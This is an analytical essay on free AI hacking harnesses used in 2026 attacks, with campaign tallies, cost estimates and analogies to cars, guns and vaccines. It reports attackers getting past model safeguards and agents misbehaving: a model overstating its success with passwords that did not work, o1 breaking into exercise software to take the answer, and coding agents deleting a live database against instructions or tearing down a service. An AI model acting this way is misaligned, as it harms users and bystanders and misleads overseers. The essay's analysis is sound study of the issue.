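A hacking program is closer than a printed gun to a weapon that anyone can download, because it needs no ammunition or workshop. In July 2026 a developer released a free one called Artex. Hackers were misusing it by August, and by November they had used it against banks, foreign ministries and the customers of a software company. In *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, Sabin (2026) describes AI-enabled hacking as still in its infancy but thinks free tools like Artex are changing the economics of cybercrime.

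The attacks of autumn 2026 are the first substantial evidence of what happens when cyber-capable AI is free to anyone. Most of that evidence comes from companies that sell cybersecurity, and their counts of targets are much more reliable than their counts of victims.

### Who can use which models

AI companies don't offer all of their strongest models to the public. Anthropic held back Mythos, which found flaws in every major operating system, and let a limited group of companies use it to repair their own software. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, had Mythos attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test doesn't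 show that Mythos could break into a well-defended company. Developers have released newer models since, so the result is best treated as a minimum for what AI models can do in late 2026.

Anyone can pay to use the leading companies' public models. The models refuse many harmful requests and the companies watch for misuse, but some attackers get past these safeguards. In November 2025 Anthropic uncovered what it called the first documented case of a fully automated cyberattack, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). Suspected Chinese state hackers had used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic closed the accounts. It also found that Claude's reports had overstated its success, sometimes listing passwords that didn't work.

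Developers of open-weight models can't cut off people who misuse them by closing their accounts. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that these models were approaching the hacking abilities of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's. In November Sam Rubin of Unit 42, the research and consulting arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, told Axios reporter Sam Sabin that they were "getting close to frontier-level capabilities". Neither statement includes a test score, and the best open-weight models are probably still some months behind.

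The gap doesn't seem to matter much to attackers. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an advisory published on 13 November, reports that Chinese models are the most common choice on attackers' copies of Artex. Attackers favour the cheaper models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which rarely refuse and are capable enough for attackers who try many targets.

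### Artex and its copies

Artex is a framework, or "harness", with no AI model of its own. It connects to whichever model the user chooses, gives it hacking tools and keeps it working towards a goal. In KJLH's *What is ARTEX*, a copy of an ABC News report, Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and the harness to the rest of the car. The user names a target and an objective. Several AI agents then plan and attempt the attack, share what they learn and change approach when something fails, without a person having to stay at the keyboard.

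The developer, who used the name Autumn-27, said that Artex was for security testing with the target's permission. Companies pay people to attack their systems in this way, and a tool that does it cheaply is useful to them. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that on 8 October, after reports of abuse, the developer denied any responsibility for other people's crimes and took the code down.

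By then it was too late, much as it had been with the plastic pistol. Other people had made hundreds of modified copies, and somebody was selling a commercial version. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) found that in late November several people were still offering Artex to anyone who wanted it.

The best indication of how far Artex spread is a count of its consoles, the control panels people use to run it, that their owners had left visible on the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 between June and 24 November, of which 7,596, or about 90 percent, first appeared after the developer withdrew the code. Some of the counted consoles belong to researchers and professional testers, and the count excludes consoles that their owners hid properly.

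Deleting every copy of Artex wouldn't remove the capability either. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), a report from the cloud-security company Wiz, lists three other frameworks that attackers have used, along with general-purpose agent software and tools that attackers built themselves.

Access to these tools therefore meets the definition of wide distribution, since nobody has to approve the user. But even ten thousand consoles would be very few compared with 300 million American vehicles, so the damage so far comes from a small group of users.

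### Targets and victims

News reports often give the number of organisations that hackers tried to break into, which can be many times the number they actually broke into. The table separates the two numbers.

| Campaign (2026) | Targeted | Breached | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn, probably Chinese intelligence gathering | At least 19 organisations | 10 | August and September |
| Artex, the Chinese state group Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations | 9 confirmed, about 140 on a looser count | 11 days from 17 October |
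| Artex, South Korean finance | Unknown | Data on about 67,000 people taken | Before mid-November |
| Artex, customers of ConnectWise | More than 2,250 client accounts | Unclear | By October |
| Artex, a group that Wiz calls ARTEX-Harvester | More than a dozen organisations | At least one | Late October to mid-November |

Unit 42 investigated the campaign that used Cairn, another free framework. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the attackers ran 25 operations, each lasting from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. They often typed little more than the target's web address and a one-line goal. They used three Chinese models, none of which refused, and seem to have switched to a stronger one when a target was hard to breach. Unit 42 couldn't tie every operation to a particular organisation, so 19 is a minimum (EconoTimes,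 *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations*, 2026).

Most of the Cairn targets were typical targets for spies, such as semiconductor suppliers and defence-policy bodies. But one was an American teachers' union, where the attackers' own logs recorded access to more than a million members' records. Those teachers are a clear case of collateral harm, because they hadn't chosen the AI tool or the union's software, and most had probably never heard of either. The attackers also overwrote a live ballot document at an industry standards body. An intelligence service would normally want to read such a document without anyone noticing, so the AI may have changed it by mistake.

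The number of victims is least certain for Vapor Panda. *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations, a success rate of under 5 percent. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) gives about 140 victims, because CrowdStrike told Kapko that roughly 70 percent of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed evidence of a break-in that gave it "moderate confidence". Both counts could be accurate, since confirming that an intruder was active inside a network takes much more evidence than finding signs that one got in. Nine is the safer minimum to quote, though the true number is probably much higher.

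According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the victims included the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and an interior ministry in the Middle East. Neither CrowdStrike's report nor the news coverage that Bot Mutiny checked cites confirmation from any government or victim. Governments rarely like to disclose that they have been spied on, so the lack of confirmation isn't strong evidence either way.

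ConnectWise sells software that other companies use to manage their clients' computers, so an attack on it can reach many businesses at once. The FBI's advisory of 13 November states that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 client accounts. Six days later, Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) carried text saying that the attack "resulted in attempted sign-ins" to them. The second wording looks like a correction. If it is, the 2,250 accounts that many readers took for victims may only have been targets of failed sign-ins.

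### More attackers, or busier ones?

Giving everyone a hacking tool could add new attackers or let existing ones attack more often. So far there is much better evidence for the second.

Vapor Panda has been breaking into organisations since at least 2021. CrowdStrike, quoted by The Hacker News, wrote that Artex lets a small team pursue more targets than it could by hand, without changing the team's mission. Meyers told Kapko that hackers typing by hand typically issue up to 40 commands an hour, and that with Artex the figure can exceed 1,500. Break-ins don't rise by the same factor of nearly 40, because much of what the agents try fails. Unit 42 believes that one person or a small team ran the whole Cairn campaign, which targeted 19 organisations within two weeks.

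The extra attempts are cheap. In a single break-in, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, that would cost $140. Some attackers avoid paying even that by stealing access to AI models. According to Greig, Amazon found groups using Artex to do this and then using the stolen access to look for more. The owner of a stolen account is billed for attacks on other people, which is an external cost.

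There is less evidence of new attackers. The FBI's advisory states that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. McCarthy and Ramati stress that Artex attacks come from many unrelated operators and should not be treated as one campaign. Both observations are consistent with many new attackers, but also with many experienced ones adopting the same free tool. None of the best-documented campaigns was clearly the work of a beginner. Attackers also still supplied a good deal of judgment. In one Cairn operation, they began with information about the target that somebody must have gathered beforehand, and a person steered Vapor Panda's agents.

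CrowdStrike's overall count of attacks by AI agents rose from about 45 in September to 126 in October, and October was not quite over when Kapko reported the figure. McCarthy and Ramati count twenty more related incidents that companies disclosed in the first three weeks of November. Some of the increase must come from closer scrutiny, because once investigators knew what Artex activity looked like, they could recognise attacks they would previously have attributed to an ordinary hacker. But requests to Wiz's emergency team for help also tripled, and a change in how attacks are classified would not usually lead companies to request emergency help.

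Those calls also affect bystanders in a way that the breach counts don't capture. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that firms that help hacked companies are stretched to capacity worldwide and that some are turning cases away. A clinic that suffers an ordinary hack may therefore wait longer for help even though no AI agent was involved, much as an extra car on a crowded road delays the drivers behind it.

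### What the attacks cost

The usual source for American losses to internet crime is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims. For 2024 it recorded losses of $16.6 billion from about 860,000 complaints, or roughly $60 per American adult. The total is about a twentieth of the $340 billion that NHTSA estimates car crashes cost the economy in 2019. The 2024 figures can only serve as a baseline because they date from well before Artex existed, and figures for 2026 won't appear until 2027.

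About 83 percent of the recorded losses came from fraud, in which someone tricks the victim into handing over money. Fake investments alone accounted for $6.6 billion. AI can help fraudsters write messages or imitate voices, but that is a different ability from finding and exploiting flaws in software.

The count also leaves out most of the damage from break-ins. Reported ransomware losses for 2024 were only about $12 million, because the figure generally excludes lost business, wages and repairs, and many companies never report an attack. If ransomware shut down a hospital's computers for a week, and the hospital refused to pay, canceled 500 operations and spent $20 million rebuilding its systems, the attack could add nothing to the ransomware total.

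Most of the autumn campaigns would also barely show up in the American count. Nobody assigns a monetary value to a foreign ministry's correspondence, and the South Korean victims fall outside the count. A teacher whose record the Cairn attackers opened has lost no money yet, and if a criminal uses the details next year, the teacher probably won't know where they came from.

Working out AI's share is even harder. Victims of theft can rarely tell whether the thief used AI. Investigators sometimes can, partly because these tools often leave identifying labels. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a notice of 5 December, lists the word "artex" in network traffic and file names among the signs to look for. If an attacker removes the label, the attack may be recorded as ordinary hacking.

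Even perfect records of who used AI wouldn't show how much harm AI caused. If a gang would have robbed ten companies by hand but robs fourteen with AI, AI was used in all fourteen robberies but caused only four of them. Calculating that number requires knowing what the gang would have done without AI. Researchers faced the same difficulty with right-to-carry laws, but there they could compare neighbouring states, and they have no such comparison for AI. Nobody seems to have a credible dollar figure for the damage that AI hacking tools did in 2026. Premise 4, that the total harm is large, is therefore unproven for AI, though the lack of a figure isn't evidence that the total is small.

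### Damage that nobody intended

AI agents also do damage that nobody intended. In 2024 OpenAI described a security exercise in which its o1 model had to break into a practice target that had failed to start. The model got into the software running the exercise and took the answer from there. This happened on test machines and hurt nobody, but the testers hadn't meant the model to enter that software.

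In July 2025 an AI agent from the company Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database while he was using it to build a program, although he had told it not to make any changes. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, and Lemkin later restored it. If the data had been lost for good, most of the harm would have fallen on Lemkin, who was the agent's user, so it wouldn't have counted as collateral.

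A closer case occurred at Amazon that December, when engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem in a cloud service, and the agent deleted the system and rebuilt it. The *Financial Times* reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad access permissions and pointed out that only one service in one region was affected. Whoever was at fault, the customers who couldn't use the service had no part in the decision to let the agent work on it.

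A single attack can also involve both misuse and accident. In July Unit 42 analysed an attack in which a Chinese-speaking hacker sent an AI agent one instruction and left it to work. According to UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the agent then chose its own targets. The owners of those systems were victims of misuse, because the hacker meant to attack somebody, but he or she may not have known who they were. The agent also made its files public by mistake, which is how the researchers learned so much about the operation.

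The September report that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers would be more serious than any of these accidents if nobody had directed the model there. But on present evidence, accidents by AI agents have done much less harm to outsiders than deliberate attacks have, so AI hacking looks more like guns than cars. That evidence is skewed towards attacks, because security companies look for attackers and publish what they find, while a company whose own agent wipes a client's files has a strong reason to keep quiet.

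### Reasons for doubt

In mid-November, several services that millions of people rely on failed within days of each other. Microsoft's email went down on a Thursday. The next day, American aviation authorities stopped flights nationwide for hours, and the FBI published its Artex advisory. Several large banks had trouble on the Monday, as did the National Security Agency on the Tuesday. Despite the timing, *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking any of the outages to Artex. Investigators had traced several to technical faults, and the NSA's came during scheduled maintenance. Computer systems often fail without being attacked, so counting every failure as an attack will overestimate the harm from AI.

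Attackers can also do a lot of damage without AI. During the same week, an unknown group planted malicious code on the websites of about 178 organisations, including CNN and Zoom, in less than a day. They did it through one company, Optimizely, whose software all the sites used. According to Sabin, AI didn't appear to be involved. Vapor Panda's agents needed 11 days to reach a similar number of targets, and many of those attempts may have failed.

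The AI agents also mostly exploit old flaws. Meyers and Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, told ABC News that hackers have used the same kinds of weakness for years. Unit 42 concluded that AI had raised the volume of attacks without making them more complex. If so, ordinary precautions still work, at least for organisations that aren't months behind on installing security updates.

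AI agents also tend to set off alarms because they try so many things so quickly, and McCarthy and Ramati call the attacks "far from stealthy". In one case that the FBI describes, security software blocked the agents' attempts to spread inside a network. Alarms are much more useful to an organisation whose staff monitor them around the clock than to a small company that doesn't check them until after the weekend. According to the FBI, some attackers gained administrator access less than three hours after choosing a target, and Hultquist points out that a thief who only wants valuable data may not care about getting caught afterwards.

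Noisy attacks are also easier to study, so what researchers know about AI attacks comes disproportionately from careless attackers. CrowdStrike could study Vapor Panda closely because the group left its controller exposed, and the July hacker's agent published its own files. Researchers can't tell whether careful attackers are rare or mostly go unnoticed.

A cautious reader might also discount the security companies' figures, since fear is good for their business. The FBI's November advisory isn't a fully independent check, because it draws partly on the companies' research. The FBI's December notice is based on the bureau's own investigations and on reports made to it. It widens the warning from Artex to all such tools and adds law enforcement to the list of targets, but, as ThreatRoundup notes, it names no victims and gives no count of incidents. The attacks are clearly real, but estimates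 of their number still come mostly from the industry.

The sceptics' best evidence is that past predictions of catastrophe have not come true. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. Fourteen years later, no known cyberattack on the United States has done damage near that scale. One likely reason is that the states able to carry out such an attack feared retaliation. Criminals have less to fear because they are harder to identify, but they mostly want money, and they make more from victims who stay in business.

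That record is a good reason to doubt forecasts of imminent disaster. It is much weaker evidence about harm that adds up from thousands of small break-ins, because nobody would expect those to cause a Pearl Harbor. In the autumn campaigns, attackers mainly took records, documents and access, and no deaths have been reported. Hultquist worries that a state might use the same tools to disrupt critical systems. The noise would then matter less, because the damage could be done before anyone had time to respond.

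## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Nobody knows how much harm AI hacking tools do in total, so people compare them with technologies whose harm is easier to count. Under Premise 6, for example, cyber-capable AI is like cars and guns in the respects that matter.

### What makes an analogy sound

In an argument from analogy, we know that two things are alike in some ways and that the first has a further feature, and we conclude that the second probably has it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in this way that other planets might support life, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis like Earth. Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge such arguments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains with an example. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with",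 said of lines, but the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups is no reason to expect congruent lines to do so.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter tests in 1966. The shared features should cause the inferred feature in the first case, and the second case must not lack anything essential to how they cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal test as a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin used a list of twelve resemblances between lightning and laboratory electricity to predict that metal points would attract lightning, without knowing the cause. But Franklin could then test his prediction, whereas nobody can give everyone a hacking tool as an experiment and take it back if the result is bad, so the causal test seems about right here. Cars kill many bystanders because hundreds of millions of people drive heavy machines fast and close together.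 AI may have as many users, but they aren't driving heavy machines, so we can infer little about AI's harm to bystanders from the number of road deaths.

The best analogy can also change with the question. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, points out that a self-driving truck is a vehicle when a court is deciding whether speed limits apply, but more like a driver or an employee when it is deciding who pays after the truck hits someone. Her main subject is weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. These are lawful if lawyers treat them as weapons, because a commander can use them lawfully, but not if lawyers treat them as soldiers, because they can't tell civilians from fighters. Crootof found that supporters and opponents of a ban both switched between the two analogies when it suited them. Dean similarly compares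 AI to a gun when he discusses deterrence and to a lawyer when he discusses fairness.

Crootof also warns that analogies limit what people imagine. The gun comparison suggests one person holding one object. An Artex attack can combine one developer's harness with another company's model, both paid for through a stolen account, so it isn't obvious what counts as the gun or who counts as its owner.

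Imperfect analogies can still be useful. Perkovich and Levite (2017), in *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, a collection of 14 such comparisons, argue that people learn a good deal from finding where an analogy fails. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and came to a similar view. For example, governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons partly because the materials are rare. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that AI models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights, so a policy that relies on scarcity won't work for those models.

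### Seven features

Each feature in the table affects how much harm bystanders suffer, who could prevent it, or what people would lose if a government restricted the technology.

| Feature | Cars | Guns | Cyber-capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Transport | Hunting, sport, and wounding or threatening people | Building, testing and repairing software, or attacking it |
| Cost of a further copy | Tens of thousands of dollars | Hundreds of dollars | Almost nothing for an open-weight model |
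| Harm one user can do in a day | Dozens of deaths | Dozens of deaths | Break-ins at many organisations, but rarely deaths so far |
| Distance between user and victim | None | Usually a few metres | Any distance |
| Ease of finding who did it | Usually easy | Police solve about six in ten American murders | Often hard |
| Common failure | Shared defects, but cars crash separately | Very rare | One flaw can expose millions of computers at once |
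| Can people copy a repair as cheaply as an attack? | No, a garage has to fix each car | No | Yes, but someone has to install it |

A car does harm as a by-product of travel, whereas a gun protects its owner only because it can hurt somebody. With software, attackers and defenders search for the same flaws in much the same way and differ only in what they do once they find one. Even Wroe, who compared AI to very big guns, grants in Open Forum that it might help solve many of humanity's greatest problems. Railways may be a closer match in this respect. In a chapter of Perkovich and Levite's collection, the historian Francis Gavin notes that railways and computer networks became so important to trade that governments found it hard to restrict their military uses.

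Building another million cars takes factories, steel and time, so regulators have a chance to notice a problem and a manufacturer to hold responsible. People can make another million copies of an open-weight model just by downloading it. Running those copies still costs money, though, which limits the number of attacks.

A driver or gunman can be in only one place at a time, but hackers could harm people in many places at once long before AI. In May 2000 a computing student in the Philippines released ILOVEYOU, an email worm that reached millions of computers within days. However, people mostly lose money, time and privacy to hacking, and seldom their lives. In 2017 three contributors to Perkovich and Levite's collection wrote that "No one has ever been killed by a cyber capability." That is no longer quite true, because a London hospital trust has since found that a long wait for a blood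 test, caused by a ransomware attack on a laboratory in 2024, contributed to a patient's death.

A driver who hits a pedestrian is at the scene, in a vehicle with a number plate, and subject to the same law as the victim. Cyberattackers can be harder to identify or prosecute. Investigators traced the ILOVEYOU worm to its author within days, but prosecutors dropped the case because the Philippines had no law against what he had done. The NotPetya malware struck in June 2017, and the White House didn't publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018. American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in 2020, with little prospect of arresting them.

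Distance and anonymity make Dean's argument for deterrence weaker for AI than for guns. If armed victims don't reliably deter muggers standing in front of them, victims with AI are unlikely to deter an attacker on another continent whom they can't identify. But a defender can block an attack without knowing who launched it, so AI could make people safer even if it deters nobody.

### One flaw in millions of computers

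One car's crash doesn't make other cars of the same model crash, even if they share a defect. The worst known shared defect is probably the Takata airbag, which could burst and spray the driver with metal. American recalls covered about 67 million of Takata's inflators. But each airbag burst only when a crash set it off, so the 28 known American deaths came one or two at a time over more than a decade, and garages replaced most of the inflators before they hurt anyone.

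Computers with the same flaw can all fail at once. Jason Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, discusses Log4j, a free component that programs use to record their activity. A flaw found in 2021 in Log4j affected hundreds of millions of devices. Healey cites simulations in which attacks became far more likely to cascade between computers once 43 percent of the computers had the same exploitable flaw. He also quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who wrote that "only monocultures enable Internet-scale failure". In a monoculture, nearly everyone runs the same software.

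NotPetya shows how far such an attack can spread beyond its target. Russian military intelligence released it through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes, and it then spread by itself. It used EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked in April 2017, to enter computers that lacked a particular Microsoft patch. It also took passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others, so a company could lose most of its computers even if it had patched all but one.

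NotPetya spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and the drug company Merck couldn't fill some of its vaccine orders. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that together reported about $1.8 billion in losses. It estimated that their customers lost another $7.3 billion, with the losses concentrated among those with few alternative suppliers. Most of the customers' losses are external costs rather than collateral harm in the strict sense, because they came from missed deliveries rather than an attack on the customers' own computers.

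These estimates are rough. The first version of the same study estimated the customers' losses at $15 billion, as Roland (2020) reported in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*. A common estimate for the whole attack is $10 billion, which appears in Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists*. According to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), the security company ESET estimated that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. That figure is more plausible as a share of infected computers than as a share of financial losses, since 80 percent of $10 billion would have been about 7 percent of Ukraine's annual output.

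NotPetya also hit companies in Russia, including the oil producer Rosneft. Perkovich and Levite describe an earlier attack that also hurt the attacker's own companies. In 1914 Britain tried to wreck Germany's economy by cutting off its trade and credit, but gave up within three months because the plan was doing so much damage to British business. The risk of similar damage might stop a government from launching a self-spreading attack, but a lone criminal with no stake in the economy has much less reason to hold back.

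An accident can spread in the same way. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), that was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services. The insurance firm Parametrix, in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. The six airlines on the list lost about $860 million, while 130 manufacturers together lost only $36 million. The total doesn't include smaller companies, public hospitals or anyone abroad.

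Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10 to 20 percent of the loss, mainly because companies had low policy limits or had agreed to bear large losses themselves. Insurers have reason to be cautious when many customers can fail at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim each year. If the claims are independent, as car crashes roughly are, the insurer will get between 80 and 120 claims in nearly every year and can set its prices accordingly. If all the customers share one flaw, it may get no claims for decades and then 10,000 in a day. The average is the same, but the insurer can learn very little about the risk from a long run of quiet years.

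Neither disaster involved AI, but AI can quickly find widely shared flaws, as Mythos did in every major operating system. It could also create new monocultures. If millions of programmers use the same model and it tends to make the same mistake, that mistake will end up in many programs. Billions of people relying on one company's model would be a monoculture in Geer's sense, however much their values differed. Zuckerberg applies the word to values when he argues that, because "Humanity is not a monoculture," no single superintelligence could serve everyone's values.

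### Repairs that everyone can copy

Shared software also lets people share repairs. When a volunteer fixes a flaw in a free program, the fix can be copied at no cost to every hospital that installs the update, whereas a gun owner who buys a safe makes only one household safer. Healey cites Windows Update as a defence that protects a whole population of users at once, and wants governments to favour such defences because defending organisations one by one costs too much.

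The weak point is getting owners to install patches. Research that Healey quotes found that attackers have the advantage before a patch exists, defenders gain it when the patch comes out, and attackers regain it as the remaining owners put off installing the patch. John Arquilla, in Perkovich and Levite's collection, compares careless computer security with American coastal cities leaving their lights on for three months after Pearl Harbor. This spared the cities the inconvenience of a blackout but harmed the crews of ships, because the lights helped German submarines find their targets.

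Automatic updates solve much of this problem, but they also carry risks. The faulty CrowdStrike file was itself defensive, since it contained signatures for recognising malware, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction, so people had to repair them by hand. Owners can pause such updates, but CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* warns that doing so weakens their protection over time. Many companies reportedly put off patches before NotPetya because they feared that an update would break their software, and the CrowdStrike outage shows that this can happen.

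Attackers can use the update system too. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had hidden malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations received it, but by Healey's figures the spies actively broke into only about 110.

Software is easy to copy, which could make AI hacking worse than gun crime but also lets defenders distribute patches widely. Guns have no equivalent of a patch, so comparing the two can't tell us which effect is larger.

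### Encryption, personal computers and vaccines

People who want AI widely distributed usually compare it to less dangerous technologies than cars and guns. Zuckerberg, for example, presents superintelligence for everyone as a continuation of putting "the power of supercomputers and the internet in everyone's pockets", and promises AI agents with privacy like that of encrypted WhatsApp messages.

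Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but it had relaxed most of the rules by 2000, when the software had already spread. Like AI, encryption software can be copied for free, works at any distance and makes culprits harder to find. Both are also prone to flaws that affect many users at once, as when the Heartbleed flaw exposed roughly half a million websites in 2014. But encryption doesn't break into computers, and ransomware gangs that use it to lock files have to get in some other way first. Its history is good evidence that governments struggle to recall software, but not that a widely available hacking tool would do little harm.

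Encrypting AI agents would be a bigger step than encrypting messages because it would hide actions as well as words. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg's proposal for a private mode in which even Meta couldn't see what people's agents were doing. Meta might then be unable to tell that someone's agent was attacking a hospital.

The personal computer shares more of the seven features with AI than cars or guns do. It has countless peaceful uses, lets one person reach millions of others, is prone to common failure and can be patched. It has also let people do a lot of damage. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, apparently without meaning to cause harm, and disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet. Few people would conclude that personal computers should have stayed in laboratories. But serious hacking took skill during the decades that produced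 this good record, and the separation of skill from ability that Schneier describes removes that limit. If the need for skill kept the damage down, this difference is essential by Hesse's second test.

Vaccines are the most favourable comparison. Crootof quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who says that malware, unlike drones and robots, can copy itself from host to host like a virus. A patch is therefore like a vaccine in that it can protect other people as well as the person who gets it. Because others share the benefit, the usual problem is that too few people get vaccinated or install patches. NotPetya fits the comparison quite well, since unpatched computers put patched ones at risk. But the comparison doesn't extend to the AI that writes the patches, because people can also use that AI to attack other people's computers, while nobody can use a measles vaccine to give someone else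 measles.

If AI could only repair software, the case for giving it to everybody would be very strong. Zuckerberg comes close to assuming this when he argues that widespread access would harden every system. His evidence is that open-source software, whose code anyone can read and improve, has proven more secure because more people can find its flaws. But people don't always look for them. Log4j is open source, and its flaw went unnoticed for about eight years. Wroe replies in Open Forum that Zuckerberg's argument is about accidental flaws, whereas security experts mainly worry about deliberate misuse. He likens releasing a model to sharing copies of the best hackers' brains and giving them loftier intentions. This comparison overstates the danger, because companies also hire good hackers to find their flaws before attackers do.

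### Which premises survive

Premise 2, that users bear only part of the harm, holds for AI regardless of the comparison with cars and guns. It may hold more strongly for AI than for cars, since a reckless driver can die in the crash, while an attacker abroad risks very little. But the premise leaves out benefits to strangers, such as when someone uses AI to find a security flaw and reports it.

Premise 5, that rules for single units miss the total, also holds. An inspector who checked one of the patched computers in a company hit by NotPetya would have found it safe from EternalBlue, but the danger came from the unpatched computers around it. Premise 3, that almost everyone gets a unit, is already nearly true of access to AI, though very few people use that access for hacking.

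Premise 1 needs rewording because the risk from AI is spread less evenly across users than the risk from cars. Almost any car is slightly dangerous to other people, whoever drives it. Most people with access to a capable model pose almost no risk of hacking anyone, but a few pose a great deal, so the average risk per user describes hardly any of them. The risk could become more evenly spread if ordinary people's AI agents begin to cause serious accidents by themselves.

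The comparison gives premise 4 very little support. Cars and guns do great harm in total because they injure people many times a day, in separate events that add up to a fairly steady number. AI hacking rarely injures anyone, and its largest losses may come from a single flaw after years of calm. Whether its total harm will be large depends on how many people attack only because they have AI, and on how quickly owners fix the flaws those people would exploit.

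## Does giving everyone the tool favour attack or defence?

In August 2026 Zuckerberg imagined that only one person had a cybersecurity superintelligence. That person could probably break into almost any computer system, and everyone else would be less secure than today. But if everyone had one, he argued, people would use it to find and repair flaws, and every system would become more secure than today. If he is right, premise 4 fails for AI, because other people's repairs would more than offset the harm each new user could do.

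Unlike Dean's argument about guns, this one doesn't depend on deterring attackers, so the evidence on gun carrying doesn't count against it.

Wroe replies in Open Forum that a stable balance is far from assured. Cold War strategists spent whole careers looking for one between two players, and AI would have 8.3 billion. Wroe adds that even if such a balance exists, the world might have to go through "cyber and other security carnage" to reach it. The nuclear comparison is the weaker point, because nuclear strategists worried that one side's preparations would frighten the other into striking first, whereas a hospital that repairs its server doesn't threaten anybody. The worry about the transition is harder to answer, because the thought experiment compares a world with one superintelligence to a world with billions and leaves out how the world gets from one to the other.

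### Between the two extremes

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, worked out a theory of what happens when attackers and defenders increase their investments in proportion. They write an attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. Earlier writers had mostly asked what ratio of A to D an attacker needs. If only that ratio mattered, proportional growth would change nothing, and three million soldiers would do as well against one million as 300,000 against 100,000.

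In practice, the total amount each side spends also matters. Suppose a country can afford to wall off only half of its border, so an invader goes round the wall. If both countries double their spending, the wall covers the whole border, and the invader's extra troops have no gap to go through. France didn't extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany went round it.

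Garfinkel and Dafoe use "gap exploitation" to mean attacking points that the defender hasn't covered, and "defensive saturation" to mean the stage at which the defender has covered nearly every point. While many gaps remain, equal growth on both sides helps the attacker, who can exploit more of them. As the gaps close, further growth helps the defender. This pattern is called *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

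In their software model, a gap is a flaw that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. The "defender" is everyone who wants the software patched, taken together. If the software has N flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is

F(A, D) = A × (N − D) ÷ N

as long as neither A nor D is greater than N. The attacker finds A flaws, and (N − D) ÷ N is the chance that the defender has missed any one of them.

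Both halves of the thought experiment fit this formula. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If only one person has the superintelligence and nobody else is looking for flaws, A is 100 and D is 0, so the attacker has 100 flaws to use. If everyone has it, A and D are both 100, so the attacker has none.

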